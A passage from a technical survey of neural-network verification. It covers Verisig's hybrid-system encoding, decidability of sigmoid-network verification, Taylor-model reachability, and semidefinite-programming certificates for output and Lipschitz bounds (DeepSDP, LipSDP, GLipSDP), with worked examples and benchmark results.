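4. The switch into mode L sets u to W(L)g + b(L).

If every hidden layer has N neurons, the hybrid system needs L + 1 modes and 2N variables, plus the clock and the output. The number of variables does not grow with depth, because each layer reuses the previous layer's variables. The clock is separate from physical time, which does not advance while the network computes.

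By induction over the layers, the values u can take in the last mode are exactly the network's outputs. The conversion therefore loses no precision, and any error comes from the program that analyzes the hybrid system.

The definition of a hybrid system in *Verisig* gives every mode the same continuous variables, so layers of different widths must share them. Ivanov and colleagues assume equal widths to simplify the notation and note that other networks only need more variables. The simplest way to handle unequal widths is to let N be the greatest width and leave the extra variables unused in narrower layers. An unused neuron has z = 0, so its g stays at 1/2, and a column of zeros in the next weight matrix prevents this value from affecting the next layer.

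The example network needs three pairs of variables. At the start, two of the g's hold the input (2, 1) and the third is unused. The first reset sets the weighted sums to (3, 1, 1). After one unit of time the activations are (0.953, 0.731, 0.731), and the last reset gives u = 0.953 + 0.731 − 0.731 = 0.953. As with the zero padding in the first section, the state has a constant length only because some entries have no meaning at some steps.

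### What an algorithm can decide

A problem is decidable if some algorithm always answers it correctly in finite time. Verification is decidable for ReLU networks with linear conditions on inputs and outputs, since a mixed-integer program can express it. Decidability is harder to establish for sigmoid networks because sigmoids contain exponentials.

Alfred Tarski found an algorithm that decides every statement about real numbers built from polynomials, comparisons, logical connectives, "for all" and "there exists". Nobody knows whether such an algorithm exists when the statements may also contain e^x. This question, Tarski's exponential function problem, has been open since the 1950s.

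Macintyre and Wilkie proved that the answer to Tarski's problem is yes if Schanuel's conjecture is true. The conjecture is that if n complex numbers are linearly independent over the rational numbers, then at least n of those numbers and their exponentials are algebraically independent, meaning that no nonzero polynomial with rational coefficients vanishes on them. Ivanov and colleagues show that a property of a sigmoid network with rational weights and biases is a statement of the kind in Tarski's problem, so verification would be decidable at any depth if the conjecture is true.

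*On the elementary theory of the real exponential field* (Berarducci and Gallinaro, 2026) derives Macintyre and Wilkie's result in a new way from axioms for the real exponential function, but it also assumes Schanuel's conjecture. *Revisiting the conjectures of Shapiro and Schanuel* (2026) describes the conjecture as widely open.

Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023) prove in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* that verification is equivalent to Tarski's problem for networks that may combine ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and a logarithmic activation, ln(relu(x) + 1). An algorithm that decides every property of such networks would therefore solve Tarski's problem. The logarithm lets a property produce an exponential by prescribing a neuron's output y, because if ln(x + 1) = y, then x = e^y − 1.

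#### One hidden layer

With a single hidden layer, Ivanov and colleagues prove decidability without the conjecture. The proof replaces each input by an exponential of it. In the sigmoid version of the example network, let p₁ = e^(−x₁) and p₂ = e^(−x₂). Then

y = 1/(1 + p₁p₂) + p₂/(p₁ + p₂) − 1/(1 + p₂).

Multiplying out the denominators leaves only polynomials, which Tarski's algorithm can handle. For fractional weights, the proof first divides the inputs by d, the product of the denominators of the first layer's weights, so that all exponents become whole numbers. A second hidden layer would need exponentials of the first layer's outputs, which this substitution would not remove.

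The theorem requires the weights to be rational, as well as e^b for every bias b in the hidden layer and e^(a/d) for every endpoint a of an input interval. The range [1, 2] does not meet the last condition because e is irrational. The slightly larger range from ln 2.7 to ln 7.4, about [0.993, 2.001], does, and any safety property proved for it also holds on [1, 2].

The theorem as printed also requires rational biases. Since e^b is irrational for every nonzero rational b, this would leave only biases of zero. But the restriction seems unnecessary. If all biases and end points are rational, their exponentials are all powers of a single number, e^(1/D) for some whole number D. This number is transcendental, so no nonzero polynomial with rational coefficients vanishes at it. A program can therefore find the sign of any such polynomial at e^(1/D) by computing e^(1/D) precisely enough, which is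 all Tarski's method requires.

#### Allowing a small error

Verification becomes decidable at any depth if we accept a small error. A problem is δ-decidable if it becomes decidable when all its constraints are relaxed by a small rational number δ. Ivanov and colleagues use an existing theorem about hybrid systems to show that verifying sigmoid networks is δ-decidable. The tool dReach provides this guarantee, but in their tests it could not handle more than a few dozen variables.

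Isac and colleagues cite a related result that deciding whether a network can reach a given output value, within a fixed error tolerance, is NP-complete for sigmoids, as it is for ReLUs. The open question about sigmoid networks therefore concerns only exact answers.

### Mountain Car and a quadrotor

Ivanov and colleagues used Flow\*, a reachability tool for nonlinear hybrid systems, in their experiments. Flow\* is not guaranteed to decide every property, but it could handle a few hundred variables.

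The first experiment used Mountain Car, a standard reinforcement learning task. A car with a weak engine has to climb a hill, and can do so only by first backing up the opposite slope to gain momentum. Its position p and velocity v change at each step according to

p ← p + v, v ← v + 0.0015u − 0.0025 cos(3p),

where the network chooses the acceleration command u between −1 and 1. The car receives a reward of 100 at the top and loses 0.1u² at every step. Researchers usually consider the task solved if the average reward over 100 random starts is at least 90. Ivanov and colleagues wanted to prove a reward of at least 90 from *every* start between −0.6 and −0.4.

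The network had two hidden layers of 16 sigmoid units and a tanh output. Because its behavior depends heavily on the starting point, the starting interval was split into 13 pieces. Verisig proved the property on 12 of them, taking 8 to 24 minutes for each and about three hours in total. It failed on the leftmost piece, from −0.6 to −0.59. A simulation from −0.6 gave a reward of only 88, so the property is false there.

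In the second experiment, a network with two hidden layers of 20 tanh units steered a quadrotor, modelled with six state variables, along a planned path. Ivanov and colleagues wanted to prove that the quadrotor never strays more than 0.32 metres from the plan in any direction, which keeps it clear of obstacles. They divided a 10-centimetre-wide square of starting positions into 16 parts and proved this for each part in 11 to 59 minutes.

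The quadrotor was harder to verify than the car because its network chooses one of eight fixed actions. If a set of states could lead to several actions, Flow\* had to follow each action separately. The number of cases could in principle grow exponentially over the 30 control steps.

### Time against depth

Ivanov and colleagues also measured how long it takes to bound a network's output without a connected physical system. They trained Mountain Car controllers with 2 to 10 layers and 16 to 128 neurons per layer. For comparison, they replaced each sigmoid with about 100 linear pieces and solved the resulting mixed-integer program with Gurobi. They chose settings that gave both methods similar approximation errors.

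The mixed-integer method was faster on small networks and on larger ones with few layers, but its running time grew exponentially with depth. Verisig's running time grew linearly because Flow\* performs the same computation for each layer. The mixed-integer method was also less predictable. With 64 neurons per layer, it took much less time for nine layers than for eight.

The linear growth applies only to running time. Flow\* over-approximates the set at each layer, and the errors can accumulate, whereas a mixed-integer solver searches for the exact extremes of the piecewise linear network. The test was also easy for an over-approximation because the input set was a short line segment, with the position varying by only 0.02 and the velocity fixed at zero.

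### Taylor models instead of artificial time

Flow\* encloses sets in Taylor models. A Taylor model of a function f over a box consists of a polynomial p and an interval I, called the remainder, such that f(x) lies in p(x) + I for every x in the box. In the original Verisig, Flow\* built these models by solving a differential equation for every neuron. In *Verifying the Safety of Autonomous Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2021), Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues instead compute a Taylor model of the sigmoid directly.

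In the example, the middle unit's input v = x₁ − x₂ lies in [−1, 1]. The second-order Taylor polynomial of the sigmoid around zero is 1/2 + v/4. The sigmoid's third derivative never exceeds 1/8 in size, so the error is at most 1/48, about 0.021. The unit's output is therefore

0.5 + 0.25(x₁ − x₂) + e, for some e in [−0.021, 0.021].

This gives the range [0.229, 0.771], slightly wider than the exact [0.269, 0.731]. But the polynomial is still written in terms of x₁ and x₂, and the analysis of the next layer can use that dependence. The method is similar to the polynomial zonotopes in an earlier section, except that it collects the errors in a separate interval.

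The network is still a hybrid system, but no time passes in its modes, and all the computation happens in the resets. Each layer is again a single step. This version was about ten times faster than the original. A typical piece of the Mountain Car problem took half a minute instead of more than ten minutes, and an adaptive cruise control problem took about 25 minutes instead of more than nine hours.

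The new version also compared well with the mixed-integer method on cruise control, where the mixed-integer runs mostly took over an hour and some had not finished after 24 hours. Those that finished had errors about ten times as large. One reason is that the mixed-integer program received a separate interval for each of the network's five inputs, although several of them depend on the same physical variables. Taylor models keep these dependencies. The new version took 50 to 100 percent longer per case than NNV, the star set tool, but NNV's sets ended up two to three times as large.

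### Verisig 2.0

A Taylor model becomes less useful as its remainder grows, because the program carries the remainder through the layers by interval arithmetic. When the program squares a polynomial, for example, it multiplies the remainder by an interval bound on the polynomial. This bound is loose if the set lies at an angle to the axes. *Verisig 2.0* (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, 2021) uses two techniques from the analysis of differential equations to slow this growth.

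The first technique, preconditioning, rotates the coordinates. After applying a layer's weights, the program collects the linear terms of the polynomials in a matrix M, with one row per neuron. It factors M as QR, where the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors and R is upper triangular. It then computes the Taylor models of the activations in the coordinates given by Q and substitutes the remaining terms afterwards. A rectangular M can be factored this way too, so layers can have different widths.

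The second technique, shrink wrapping, removes the remainder when it exceeds both 10⁻⁶ and 1 percent of the set's total range. The program encloses the set in a box and describes the box with new variables and no remainder. This makes the set slightly larger once, but the program can then track the whole box through polynomials.

*Verisig 2.0* also processes the neurons of a layer in parallel. Ivanov and colleagues tested it on 17 combinations of a physical system and a network controller, and it verified 16, while the previous version verified 11. ReachNN\*, which fits polynomials to samples of the network's output, verified 9 of the 13 it could handle. NNV verified none of the same 13, probably because star sets are much looser for smooth activations than for ReLU.

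The table shows the time in seconds for some of these cases. ReachNN\* ran on a graphics processor.

| System and hidden layers | Verisig 2.0, 40 cores | Verisig 2.0, 1 core | Previous version | ReachNN\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-variable oscillator, 3 × 20 | 50 | 83 | 136 | 13,402 |
| Three-variable system, 3 × 100 | 51 | 196 | 1,063 | 31 |
| Adaptive cruise control, 3 × 20 | 529 | 1,512 | not proved | crashed |
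| Mountain Car, 2 × 16 | 48 | 52 | 33 | not applicable |
| Mountain Car, 2 × 200 | 1,241 | 4,311 | not proved | not applicable |
| Racing car, 2 × 64 | 3,411 | 3,654 | 52,021 | not applicable |

The cruise control property is stricter here than in the earlier tests because the two cars have to end up in a small target region. The paper's headline speed-ups, up to 21 times over the previous version and 268 times over ReachNN\*, rely on 40 cores. On a single core, the largest speed-ups are about 14 and 161 times.

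The two techniques slow the growth of the remainder but do not stop it. On Mountain Car, the remainder grew much faster for larger networks, and Ivanov and colleagues left a careful study of network size to later work. *POLAR-Express* (2023) describes a later tool that also passes Taylor models through the layers. In the paper's tests, the tool was faster than six others and computed tighter sets.

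### Networks that contain real flows

Verisig uses differential equations to compute sigmoids, whereas in a neural ODE, introduced in the first section, a differential equation is part of the network itself. In *Reachability Analysis of a General Class of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues (2022) study networks that mix ordinary layers with layers that follow a flow dz/dt = g(z) for a set time, where g is itself a small network.

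The last layer of g must output a vector of the same length as z, because a flow cannot change the length of its state, but the earlier layers of g can have any width. The ordinary layers between flows can change the dimension. One network in the paper takes a single input, expands it to two variables for each of its two flows, and ends with a single output.

The tool, an extension of NNV, bounds the reachable set layer by layer, as for an ordinary network. It uses star sets for the ordinary layers and for linear flows, which are easy to handle because a linear flow over a fixed time is a linear map. For nonlinear flows, it uses CORA's zonotopes or polynomial zonotopes, which enclose the motion in many small time steps. The result is sound but not complete.

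The flows take most of the time. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues added variables to the flow's state in a model of a damped oscillator. The fastest method, zonotopes with a fixed time step, took 34 seconds with no added variables, 146 with one and 441 with two. The other three methods took 202 to 654 seconds with none, and all exceeded the two-hour limit with two.

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues also compared their tool with others on networks that consist of a single flow. Flow\* was the fastest on a linear spiral, at about 4 seconds, but timed out on every nonlinear flow. On a model of a pole balanced on a cart, over two seconds of simulated time, JuliaReach took 36 seconds, their tool took 835, and GoTube took 3,066. GoTube's bounds hold only with a stated probability. They caution that they tried only three to five settings per tool.

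Linear flows made it feasible to verify much larger networks. The tests checked whether six classifiers of handwritten digits, each with one linear flow, kept their classification when every pixel changed by up to 2 on a scale of 0 to 255. The three fully connected classifiers were provably robust on 96 to 98 percent of 50 test images, in at most half a second per image. The largest convolutional classifier was robust on all 50 but took 29 minutes per image. The pixel changes were less than a tenth as large as those in the DeepZ tests.

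A final test used six random networks of increasing size, each with two nonlinear flows. The flows had two state variables in the smallest network and five in the largest. For the smallest input set, the analysis took between 16 and 224 seconds. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues found that the number of variables in the flows affected the time far more than the number of inputs and outputs did. But the times were erratic. For the largest input set, the second-largest network took 1,226 seconds and the largest took 244, although their flows had the same number of variables.

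## Quadratic certificates, for the whole network or for each layer

The verifiers described so far pass an object such as a box, a zonotope or a linear function through the layers. Another approach is to list inequalities that the inputs and every unit must satisfy, then look for a weighted sum of them that proves the property. This approach comes from robust control, where engineers use quadratic inequalities to describe the parts of a system that are nonlinear, uncertain or changing with time. In a network, these parts are the activation functions.

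### Replacing activations by inequalities

Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019), in *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints*, remove the activation functions and keep only inequalities between each unit's input z and output h. A property that holds for all values satisfying these inequalities also holds for the network. For ReLU, the conditions are

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h(z − h) = 0.

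The last one forces h to be either 0 or z, and the other two pick the larger, so together they describe ReLU exactly.

Other activations need weaker descriptions. The curve of tanh lies between the horizontal axis and the line h = z, which gives h(z − h) ≥ 0. Its slope is also never below 0 or above 1, so any two points (z, h) and (z′, h′) on the curve satisfy

(h − h′)((z − z′) − (h − h′)) ≥ 0.

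The two points can belong to different units, as long as both units use the same activation function. The inequality therefore links pairs of units anywhere in the network, even in layers of different widths.

Inequalities also describe the input set. If x lies between l and u, then (x − l)(u − x) ≥ 0. Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas give similar descriptions for polytopes, zonotopes and ellipsoids.

### The S-procedure

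The S-procedure is the standard way to combine such inequalities. Suppose we know that the quadratic expressions q₁, q₂, … are never negative, and want to prove the same of another expression q. It is enough to find multipliers τ₁, τ₂, … ≥ 0 for which

q − τ₁q₁ − τ₂q₂ − …

is a sum of squares.

In the example network with x₁ and x₂ in [1, 2], y = x₁ + h, where h is the output of the middle unit and z = x₁ − x₂ is its input. To prove that y never exceeds 3, we can use the multipliers 2, 1 and 1:

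3 − y = 2(x₁ − 1)(2 − x₁) + (x₂ − 1)(2 − x₂) + h(z − h) + a² + (a − g/2)² + (b − g/2)² + g²/2,

where a = 2 − x₁, b = x₂ − 1 and g = 1 − h. The first three terms are never negative because of the constraints, and the rest are squares. For the lower bound, y − 1 = (x₁ − 1)(2 − x₁) + (x₁ − 1)² + h. The two certificates give the interval [1, 3], which is the true range.

A computer finds the multipliers by semidefinite programming. A quadratic expression is a sum of squares exactly when its symmetric matrix M is positive semidefinite, written M ⪰ 0, which means vᵀMv ≥ 0 for every vector v. Here the entries of M depend linearly on the multipliers and on the bound we want to prove. A semidefinite program optimizes a linear function under such matrix conditions, and general-purpose solvers handle it in polynomial time. If the solver finds no multipliers, the property may still be true.

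### DeepSDP: one vector for all layers

In a deep network, the inequalities involve the states of several layers. Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas therefore stack the input and all hidden states into a single vector,

(x(0), x(1), …, x(L−1), 1),

which is a whole trajectory of the system. The final 1 lets the matrix include linear and constant terms. For the example network, the vector has 2 + 3 + 1 = 6 entries. For an ACAS Xu network, it has 306. A change of width only changes the size of a block, because each weight matrix W(k) links the block for layer k−1 to the block for layer k.

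The method, called DeepSDP, adds three matrices, one each for the input set, the activations and the output property. In the simplest case, the property is a half-space c·y ≤ d, and a semidefinite program minimizes d. Each direction c needs its own program, and the half-spaces for several directions together enclose the outputs in a polytope. The method can also search for the smallest ellipsoid that contains the outputs.

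Fazlyab and colleagues compared DeepSDP with an exact mixed-integer program, an earlier semidefinite relaxation and a linear relaxation. They used 100 random ReLU networks for each depth, all with ten inputs and one output. The table gives the average upper bound on the output (lower is better) and DeepSDP's average time.

| Hidden layers | Exact | DeepSDP | Earlier semidefinite method | Linear relaxation | DeepSDP time |
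|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.07 | 1.12 | 1.13 | 1.81 | 0.8 s |
| 2 | 2.04 | 2.52 | 2.74 | 7.62 | 8 s |
| 3 | – | 11.08 | 12.21 | 50.60 | 34 s |
| 4 | – | 47.74 | 54.15 | 368.65 | 79 s |
| 5 | – | 218.8 | 266.3 | 3,004.9 | 165 s |

The linear relaxation's bound takes negligible time to compute, but at five layers it is almost 14 times as large as DeepSDP's. DeepSDP's bound grows more than fourfold with each of the last three layers. Without exact values beyond two layers, it is unclear how much of this growth is in the exact value and how much is looseness in the bound.

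Within a single layer, dropping the links between pairs of units did not loosen the bounds, but in networks with several layers, links across layers were very effective. A network with n hidden units has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, or 44,850 for an ACAS Xu network, which is too many for a semidefinite solver. Most of the links were redundant, but Fazlyab and colleagues had no way to tell in advance which would matter.

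### Better inequalities for tanh

The general inequalities for tanh also hold for many other functions, so they describe tanh only loosely. *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (Khalife, Farhood and Garoche, 2026) presents a program that finds inequalities to fit a given activation on a given range. The program takes sample points on and off the activation's curve, then solves a small optimization problem to find a quadratic function that is positive at the points on the curve and negative at the others.

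A candidate that holds at every sample may still fail between them, so the program then verifies each one. It replaces tanh with a degree-seven polynomial on each of several intervals, with a proven error bound, and looks for a sum-of-squares proof that the candidate is nonnegative everywhere in the resulting band. For inputs between −20 and 20, this produced eight inequalities, and Khalife and colleagues added the obvious one, h² ≤ 1.

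They tested these inequalities in a DeepSDP-style program on 2,700 random tanh networks with 10 to 40 inputs, two to six hidden layers and 16 to 64 units per layer. The general inequalities gave output intervals 39 to 95 percent wider than these did, depending on the architecture. The intervals from NNV's approximate stars were 36 to 104 percent wider, and those from CORA's zonotopes were 10 to 36 percent wider.

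How the new method compared with α-CROWN depended on the width of the network. With 16 units per layer, α-CROWN's intervals were on average 8 percent narrower than the new method's. With 64 units per layer, α-CROWN's intervals were wider for every depth and input size, by up to 27 percent. Khalife and colleagues link this to the fact that linear bounds are known to lose precision in wide networks.

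The precision takes a lot of computing time. On the largest networks, the new method needed 378 seconds, compared with 22 for α-CROWN on a graphics processor, 22 for NNV and 0.12 for CORA. With the general inequalities, the same program took 18 seconds, because each unit had two multipliers instead of nine.

The advantage was much smaller on a trained network. Khalife and colleagues bounded the outputs of an aircraft controller with 27 inputs and two hidden layers of 64 tanh units, in 180 directions for each of two pairs of outputs. Their bounds were 6.4 percent tighter than NNV's and 1.2 percent tighter than α-CROWN's, but took 28.5 seconds to compute, compared with 18.6 for NNV and 3.6 for α-CROWN.

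### Tighter coupling for ReLU

For ReLU, the inequalities for a single unit are already exact, so any improvement must come from relations between units. Khalife and colleagues use the fact that h and h − z are nonnegative for every ReLU. The product of two such quantities from different units, such as h₁(h₂ − z₂), is therefore also nonnegative, which gives a new quadratic inequality. To limit the number of products, they divide the units into blocks of at most ten and link only units in the same block.

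They also tighten the bounds on each unit's input, which the stacked certificate relies on and which DeepSDP takes from interval bound propagation. For each layer in order, they solve semidefinite programs to find a polytope that contains the layer's outputs, and then linear programs to find the input range of each unit in the next layer.

The table shows results for the ACAS Xu networks on the input range of property 1. Each width is for the first of the five outputs, averaged over the networks.

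| Method | Interval width | Time |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 5,241.5 | 0.16 s per network |
| α-CROWN | 373.3 | 3.1 s per network |
| NNV | 332.0 | 5.9 s per network |
| Exact inequalities for each ReLU | 182.2 | 8.3 s per bound |
| With linked blocks | 128.2 | 239 s per bound |
| With linked blocks and polytopes | 93.1 | 258 s per bound, plus the polytopes |

A network with five outputs has ten bounds, so the tightest method needs about 43 minutes per network to compute them one after another, not counting the polytopes. Other tools can use that time to split the input set, and the best of them need less than two minutes for any ACAS Xu case. The tighter ranges for the hidden units may be more useful than the final bounds, since α-CROWN's output intervals narrowed by about a third when Khalife and colleagues gave it those ranges. With input splitting, their own method proved properties 1, 3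 and 4 for every network those properties apply to.

### LipSDP: comparing two inputs

Quadratic inequalities can also bound a network's Lipschitz constant. Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, run two inputs through the network and keep track of the differences between their states. The biases cancel. Let Δ be the difference between the inputs and δ the difference between the hidden states of a network with one hidden layer. The difference between the inputs to unit i is then (W(1)Δ)_i, and the slope inequality gives

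δ_i((W(1)Δ)_i − δ_i) ≥ 0.

The method, LipSDP, gives each unit a multiplier λ_i ≥ 0 and collects these in a diagonal matrix Λ. A number γ is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant if

γ²|Δ|² − |W(2)δ|² ≥ 2δᵀΛ(W(1)Δ − δ)

for all vectors Δ and δ. The right-hand side is never negative for differences that the network can produce, so the output difference W(2)δ is at most γ times as long as Δ. The condition is again a semidefinite matrix inequality, and the program minimizes γ² over the multipliers.

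The simplest alternative multiplies the spectral norms of the weight matrices. A matrix's spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. Both matrices of the example network have norm √3, so the product is 3. The true Lipschitz constant is √5, about 2.24, which is the length of the gradient (2, −1) where all three units are on.

With all three multipliers equal to 3, or Λ = 3I, we can find the worst δ for each Δ by completing the square. The condition then becomes

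γ²(Δ₁² + Δ₂²) ≥ 5Δ₁² − 2Δ₁Δ₂ + 5Δ₂².

The right-hand side is largest relative to the left in the direction (1, −1), where it equals 6 times the squared length. This choice therefore certifies γ = √6, about 2.45. The unequal multipliers 4, 1.8 and 3.3 give a tighter bound of about 2.27, within 2 percent of the true constant.

For a network with several layers, LipSDP stacks the differences at all layers into one vector, as DeepSDP stacks the states. With one multiplier per unit, it took 5 seconds for a hidden layer of 500 units and 12 minutes for one of 3,000. To analyze a network of 500 layers with 100 units each, Fazlyab and colleagues split it into groups of five layers and multiplied the groups' Lipschitz bounds, which also took 12 minutes. The product is a valid bound, but it can be much larger than one computed for the whole network at once.

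#### An error in the original method

The most precise version of LipSDP also linked pairs of units, as DeepSDP does. *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (Pauli, Koch and colleagues, 2020) showed that these links are invalid in LipSDP. They work in DeepSDP because it compares two values of the same function, but LipSDP compares two changes, and the change in a unit's output depends on its starting input as well as on the change in that input.

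For instance, suppose one ReLU's input rises from −1.5 to 0 and another's rises from 0 to 1. The first input rises more, but its output stays at 0 while the second output rises by 1. This violates the proposed inequality.

The error leads to false certificates. Pauli, Koch and colleagues give a small tanh network that closely follows a cosine and so has a Lipschitz constant of about 1. Both of its hidden units have the same input weight, and linking them cancels the input's effect from the matrix. The faulty version then certifies any positive number as a Lipschitz bound.

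LipSDP is correct with one multiplier per unit and no links, and later work uses it in this form. But *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, a review from July 2026, still cites the faulty lemma when defining the permitted multipliers. The fault does not affect DeepSDP's links.

### GLipSDP: one inequality per layer

LipSDP's stacked matrix grows with every layer. In a 2024 paper, Pauli and colleagues replace it with a chain of smaller matrices, in a method called GLipSDP. They treat the layers as time steps, although they warn that the states belong to different spaces, and apply dynamic programming, which solves a problem over many steps by working backwards from the last.

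Let x(k) and x′(k) be the states at layer k for two different inputs. Define a function V_k for each layer by starting at the output and going back:

- V_L(x(L), x′(L)) = |x(L) − x′(L)|²
- V_{k−1}(x(k−1), x′(k−1)) = V_k(f_k(x(k−1)), f_k(x′(k−1))).

V_k is the squared distance between the outputs that two states at layer k lead to. In control terms, it is the value function of a problem with only a terminal cost. The Lipschitz constant is the smallest γ for which V_0 never exceeds γ²|x(0) − x′(0)|².

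These functions are as complicated as the network itself, but a proof does not need them exactly. It is enough to find functions that never increase along the way:

γ²|x(0) − x′(0)|² ≥ V_1(x(1), x′(1)) ≥ … ≥ V_L(x(L), x′(L)) ≥ |x(L) − x′(L)|².

Each inequality involves only one layer. The state dimension can change from layer to layer because the chain compares only the values of V_{k−1} and V_k, which are numbers.

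To make the search finite, GLipSDP uses quadratic functions. With Δ(k) = x(k) − x′(k), it sets

V_k = Δ(k)ᵀ X_k Δ(k),

where X_k is a symmetric matrix with n_k rows and columns. At the two ends, X_0 = γ²I and X_L = I. For the steps in between, we need

Δ(k−1)ᵀ X_{k−1} Δ(k−1) ≥ Δ(k)ᵀ X_k Δ(k)

whenever the layer maps the two earlier states to the two later ones. The slope inequalities give 2Δ(k)ᵀΛ_k(W(k)Δ(k−1) − Δ(k)) ≥ 0, so it suffices that the left side minus the right side is at least this large for all vectors Δ(k−1) and Δ(k). As a matrix condition, with a semicolon between the two rows of blocks, this is

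[ X_{k−1}, −W(k)ᵀΛ_k ; −Λ_kW(k), 2Λ_k − X_k ] ⪰ 0.

The matrix has n_{k−1} + n_k rows, and the rectangular W(k) appears in the off-diagonal blocks, between the two square blocks. For a last layer without an activation, the only condition is X_{L−1} ⪰ W(L)ᵀW(L). The program minimizes γ² jointly over all the matrices X_k and Λ_k.

In the example network we can take X_1 = W(2)ᵀW(2), so V_1 is the squared difference between the outputs. With Λ_1 = 3I and X_0 = 6I, the layer inequality is the same as LipSDP's condition because there is only one hidden layer. For the inputs (2, 1) and (1, 2), the chain is 12 ≥ 4 ≥ 4, and the outputs are 3 and 1, so their squared difference is 4.

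#### Other kinds of layers

GLipSDP also covers convolutional layers, which apply the same small filter at every position of an image. It uses the same matrix for every pixel, so the matrix's size depends on the number of channels but not on the size of the image. LipSDP would first have to rewrite the layer as a fully connected one. For a 14 × 14 grid with eight channels, each state would have 1,568 entries, while GLipSDP's matrix for one pixel is 8 × 8. Where the network flattens the image into a vector, GLipSDP builds a larger matrix with one copy of the per-pixel matrix for each pixel along its diagonal. It has separate matrix inequalities for residual layers and for pooling layers, which merge neighboring pixels.

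### Why splitting by layer loses nothing

Pauli and colleagues prove that, for fully connected networks, the chain with V_k restricted to quadratic functions gives exactly the same bound as LipSDP's single large inequality, even though the exact value functions of a ReLU network are not quadratic.

This is because each layer is directly connected only to its neighbors, so the nonzero blocks of LipSDP's stacked matrix lie on the diagonal and directly beside it. Suppose the stacked inequality holds for some multipliers. If we fix Δ(k) and maximize the sum of the later layers' terms over the differences at those layers, the result is a quadratic function of Δ(k), because maximizing a quadratic expression over some of its variables leaves a quadratic expression in the others. The matrix of this function can serve as X_k. The proof removes one layer at a time in this way to find each X_k.

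Conversely, adding the layer inequalities gives the stacked one, because the terms with X_1, …, X_{L−1} cancel. Both methods lose precision only when they replace the activations with slope inequalities. After that step, quadratic value functions are sufficient.

*Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) had already split LipSDP's matrix without changing the result, using a general theorem about matrices with this pattern of zeros. For fully connected networks, the resulting small inequalities correspond to GLipSDP's. Dynamic programming derives the same decomposition from the order of the layers and extends it to other layer types.

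### Four sources of looseness

Pauli and colleagues list four places where GLipSDP can lose precision:

- The quadratic constraints allow more behavior than the activations show.
- Some layer types restrict X_k. A convolutional layer needs the same matrix at every pixel, and a layer that takes the maximum over neighboring pixels needs a diagonal one.
- The method treats images as infinite signals, although real ones end at a border.
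- The value functions are quadratic.

The restrictions on X_k and the treatment of images do not arise in a fully connected network, which leaves only the constraints on the activations. The quadratic value functions then give bounds as tight as LipSDP's. In a convolutional network, rewriting the layers as fully connected ones avoids the restrictions and can tighten the bound, but takes far more computation.

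### Experiments with GLipSDP

Pauli and colleagues first tested both methods on random fully connected networks with 2 to 64 layers of 16, 32 or 64 units, using a laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory. LipSDP and GLipSDP gave the same bounds, as the theorem predicts. LipSDP was faster up to 8 layers, and GLipSDP was faster beyond that. GLipSDP's small inequalities are easier to solve, but every boundary between them adds an unknown matrix X_k.

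One can also group several layers into one inequality and use value functions only between groups. The grouping affects the computation time but never the bound. The fastest choice was eight groups of four layers for a network with 32 layers of 32 units, and four groups of eight layers for one with 32 layers of 64 units.

On convolutional networks, LipSDP ran out of memory in every case except the smallest, which had two layers and eight channels. GLipSDP matched the bounds of an earlier method designed for convolutions, and its advantage in speed grew with depth.

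The most precise result came from an 18-layer residual network with fully connected layers, trained to classify handwritten digits. GLipSDP bounded its Lipschitz constant by 13.644 in 229 seconds, and a search for strongly stretched pairs of inputs showed that the constant is at least 13.32. Multiplying the layers' norms gave a bound of 25.973, and analyzing each residual layer separately and multiplying the results gave between 24 and 25. Most of the precision therefore comes from the matrices X_k, which, unlike a Lipschitz constant for each layer, record the directions in which the layer stretches its inputs.

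The method did not scale to larger convolutional networks. GLipSDP ran out of memory on a CIFAR-10 classifier with six convolutional layers. A version that multiplied the bounds for four parts of the network took more than seven hours and gave a Lipschitz bound of 1,273, although the search found no stretching factor above 31.

### Faster bounds

Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization*, avoid semidefinite programs altogether. Their method, LipLT, splits each activation into a linear part and a remainder. For ReLU, relu(v) = v/2 + |v|/2. The linear parts of successive layers combine into one matrix, whose norm the program computes directly, and the remainder has slopes between −½ and ½. For the example network, this gives

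½|W(2)W(1)| + ½|W(2)||W(1)| = (√5 + 3)/2,

about 2.62, where |·| is the spectral norm. The result is never worse than the product of norms. LipLT is less precise than LipSDP, as the residual network confirms, where it gave 18.619. But it scales to much larger networks and is fast enough to use during training.

A compromise is to keep the layer inequalities but solve them one after another instead of together. If X_{k−1} and Λ_k are known, the largest permitted X_k is

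X_k = 2Λ_k − Λ_kW(k) X_{k−1}⁻¹ W(k)ᵀΛ_k.

A single pass from input to output, starting from X_0 = I, computes all the matrices. The bound γ² is then the largest eigenvalue of W(L) X_{L−1}⁻¹ W(L)ᵀ. In the example network, Λ_1 = I/2 reproduces the bound √6, while Λ_1 = I/3 gives √6.5, about 2.55. The drawback is that the program must choose each Λ_k before processing the later layers.

ECLipsE, which Yuezhu Xu and S. Sivaranjani published in 2024, solves one small semidefinite program per layer, in sequence. A faster variant replaces these programs with explicit formulas.

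Scalability remains the main obstacle for methods that optimize the matrices. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) says that LipSDP and its descendants still generally scale much worse than the product of norms.

### From a Lipschitz constant to output bounds

If every permitted input lies within a distance r of a centre c, each output of the network lies within γr of its value at c. For the example network on [1, 2]², the centre is (1.5, 1.5), where y = 1.5. The corners of the box are √0.5 ≈ 0.707 from the centre, so r = √0.5.

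| Method | Lipschitz bound | Output interval |
|---|---|---|
| Product of norms | 3 | [−0.62, 3.62] |
| LipLT | 2.62 | [−0.35, 3.35] |
| LipSDP or GLipSDP, Λ = 3I | 2.45 | [−0.23, 3.23] |
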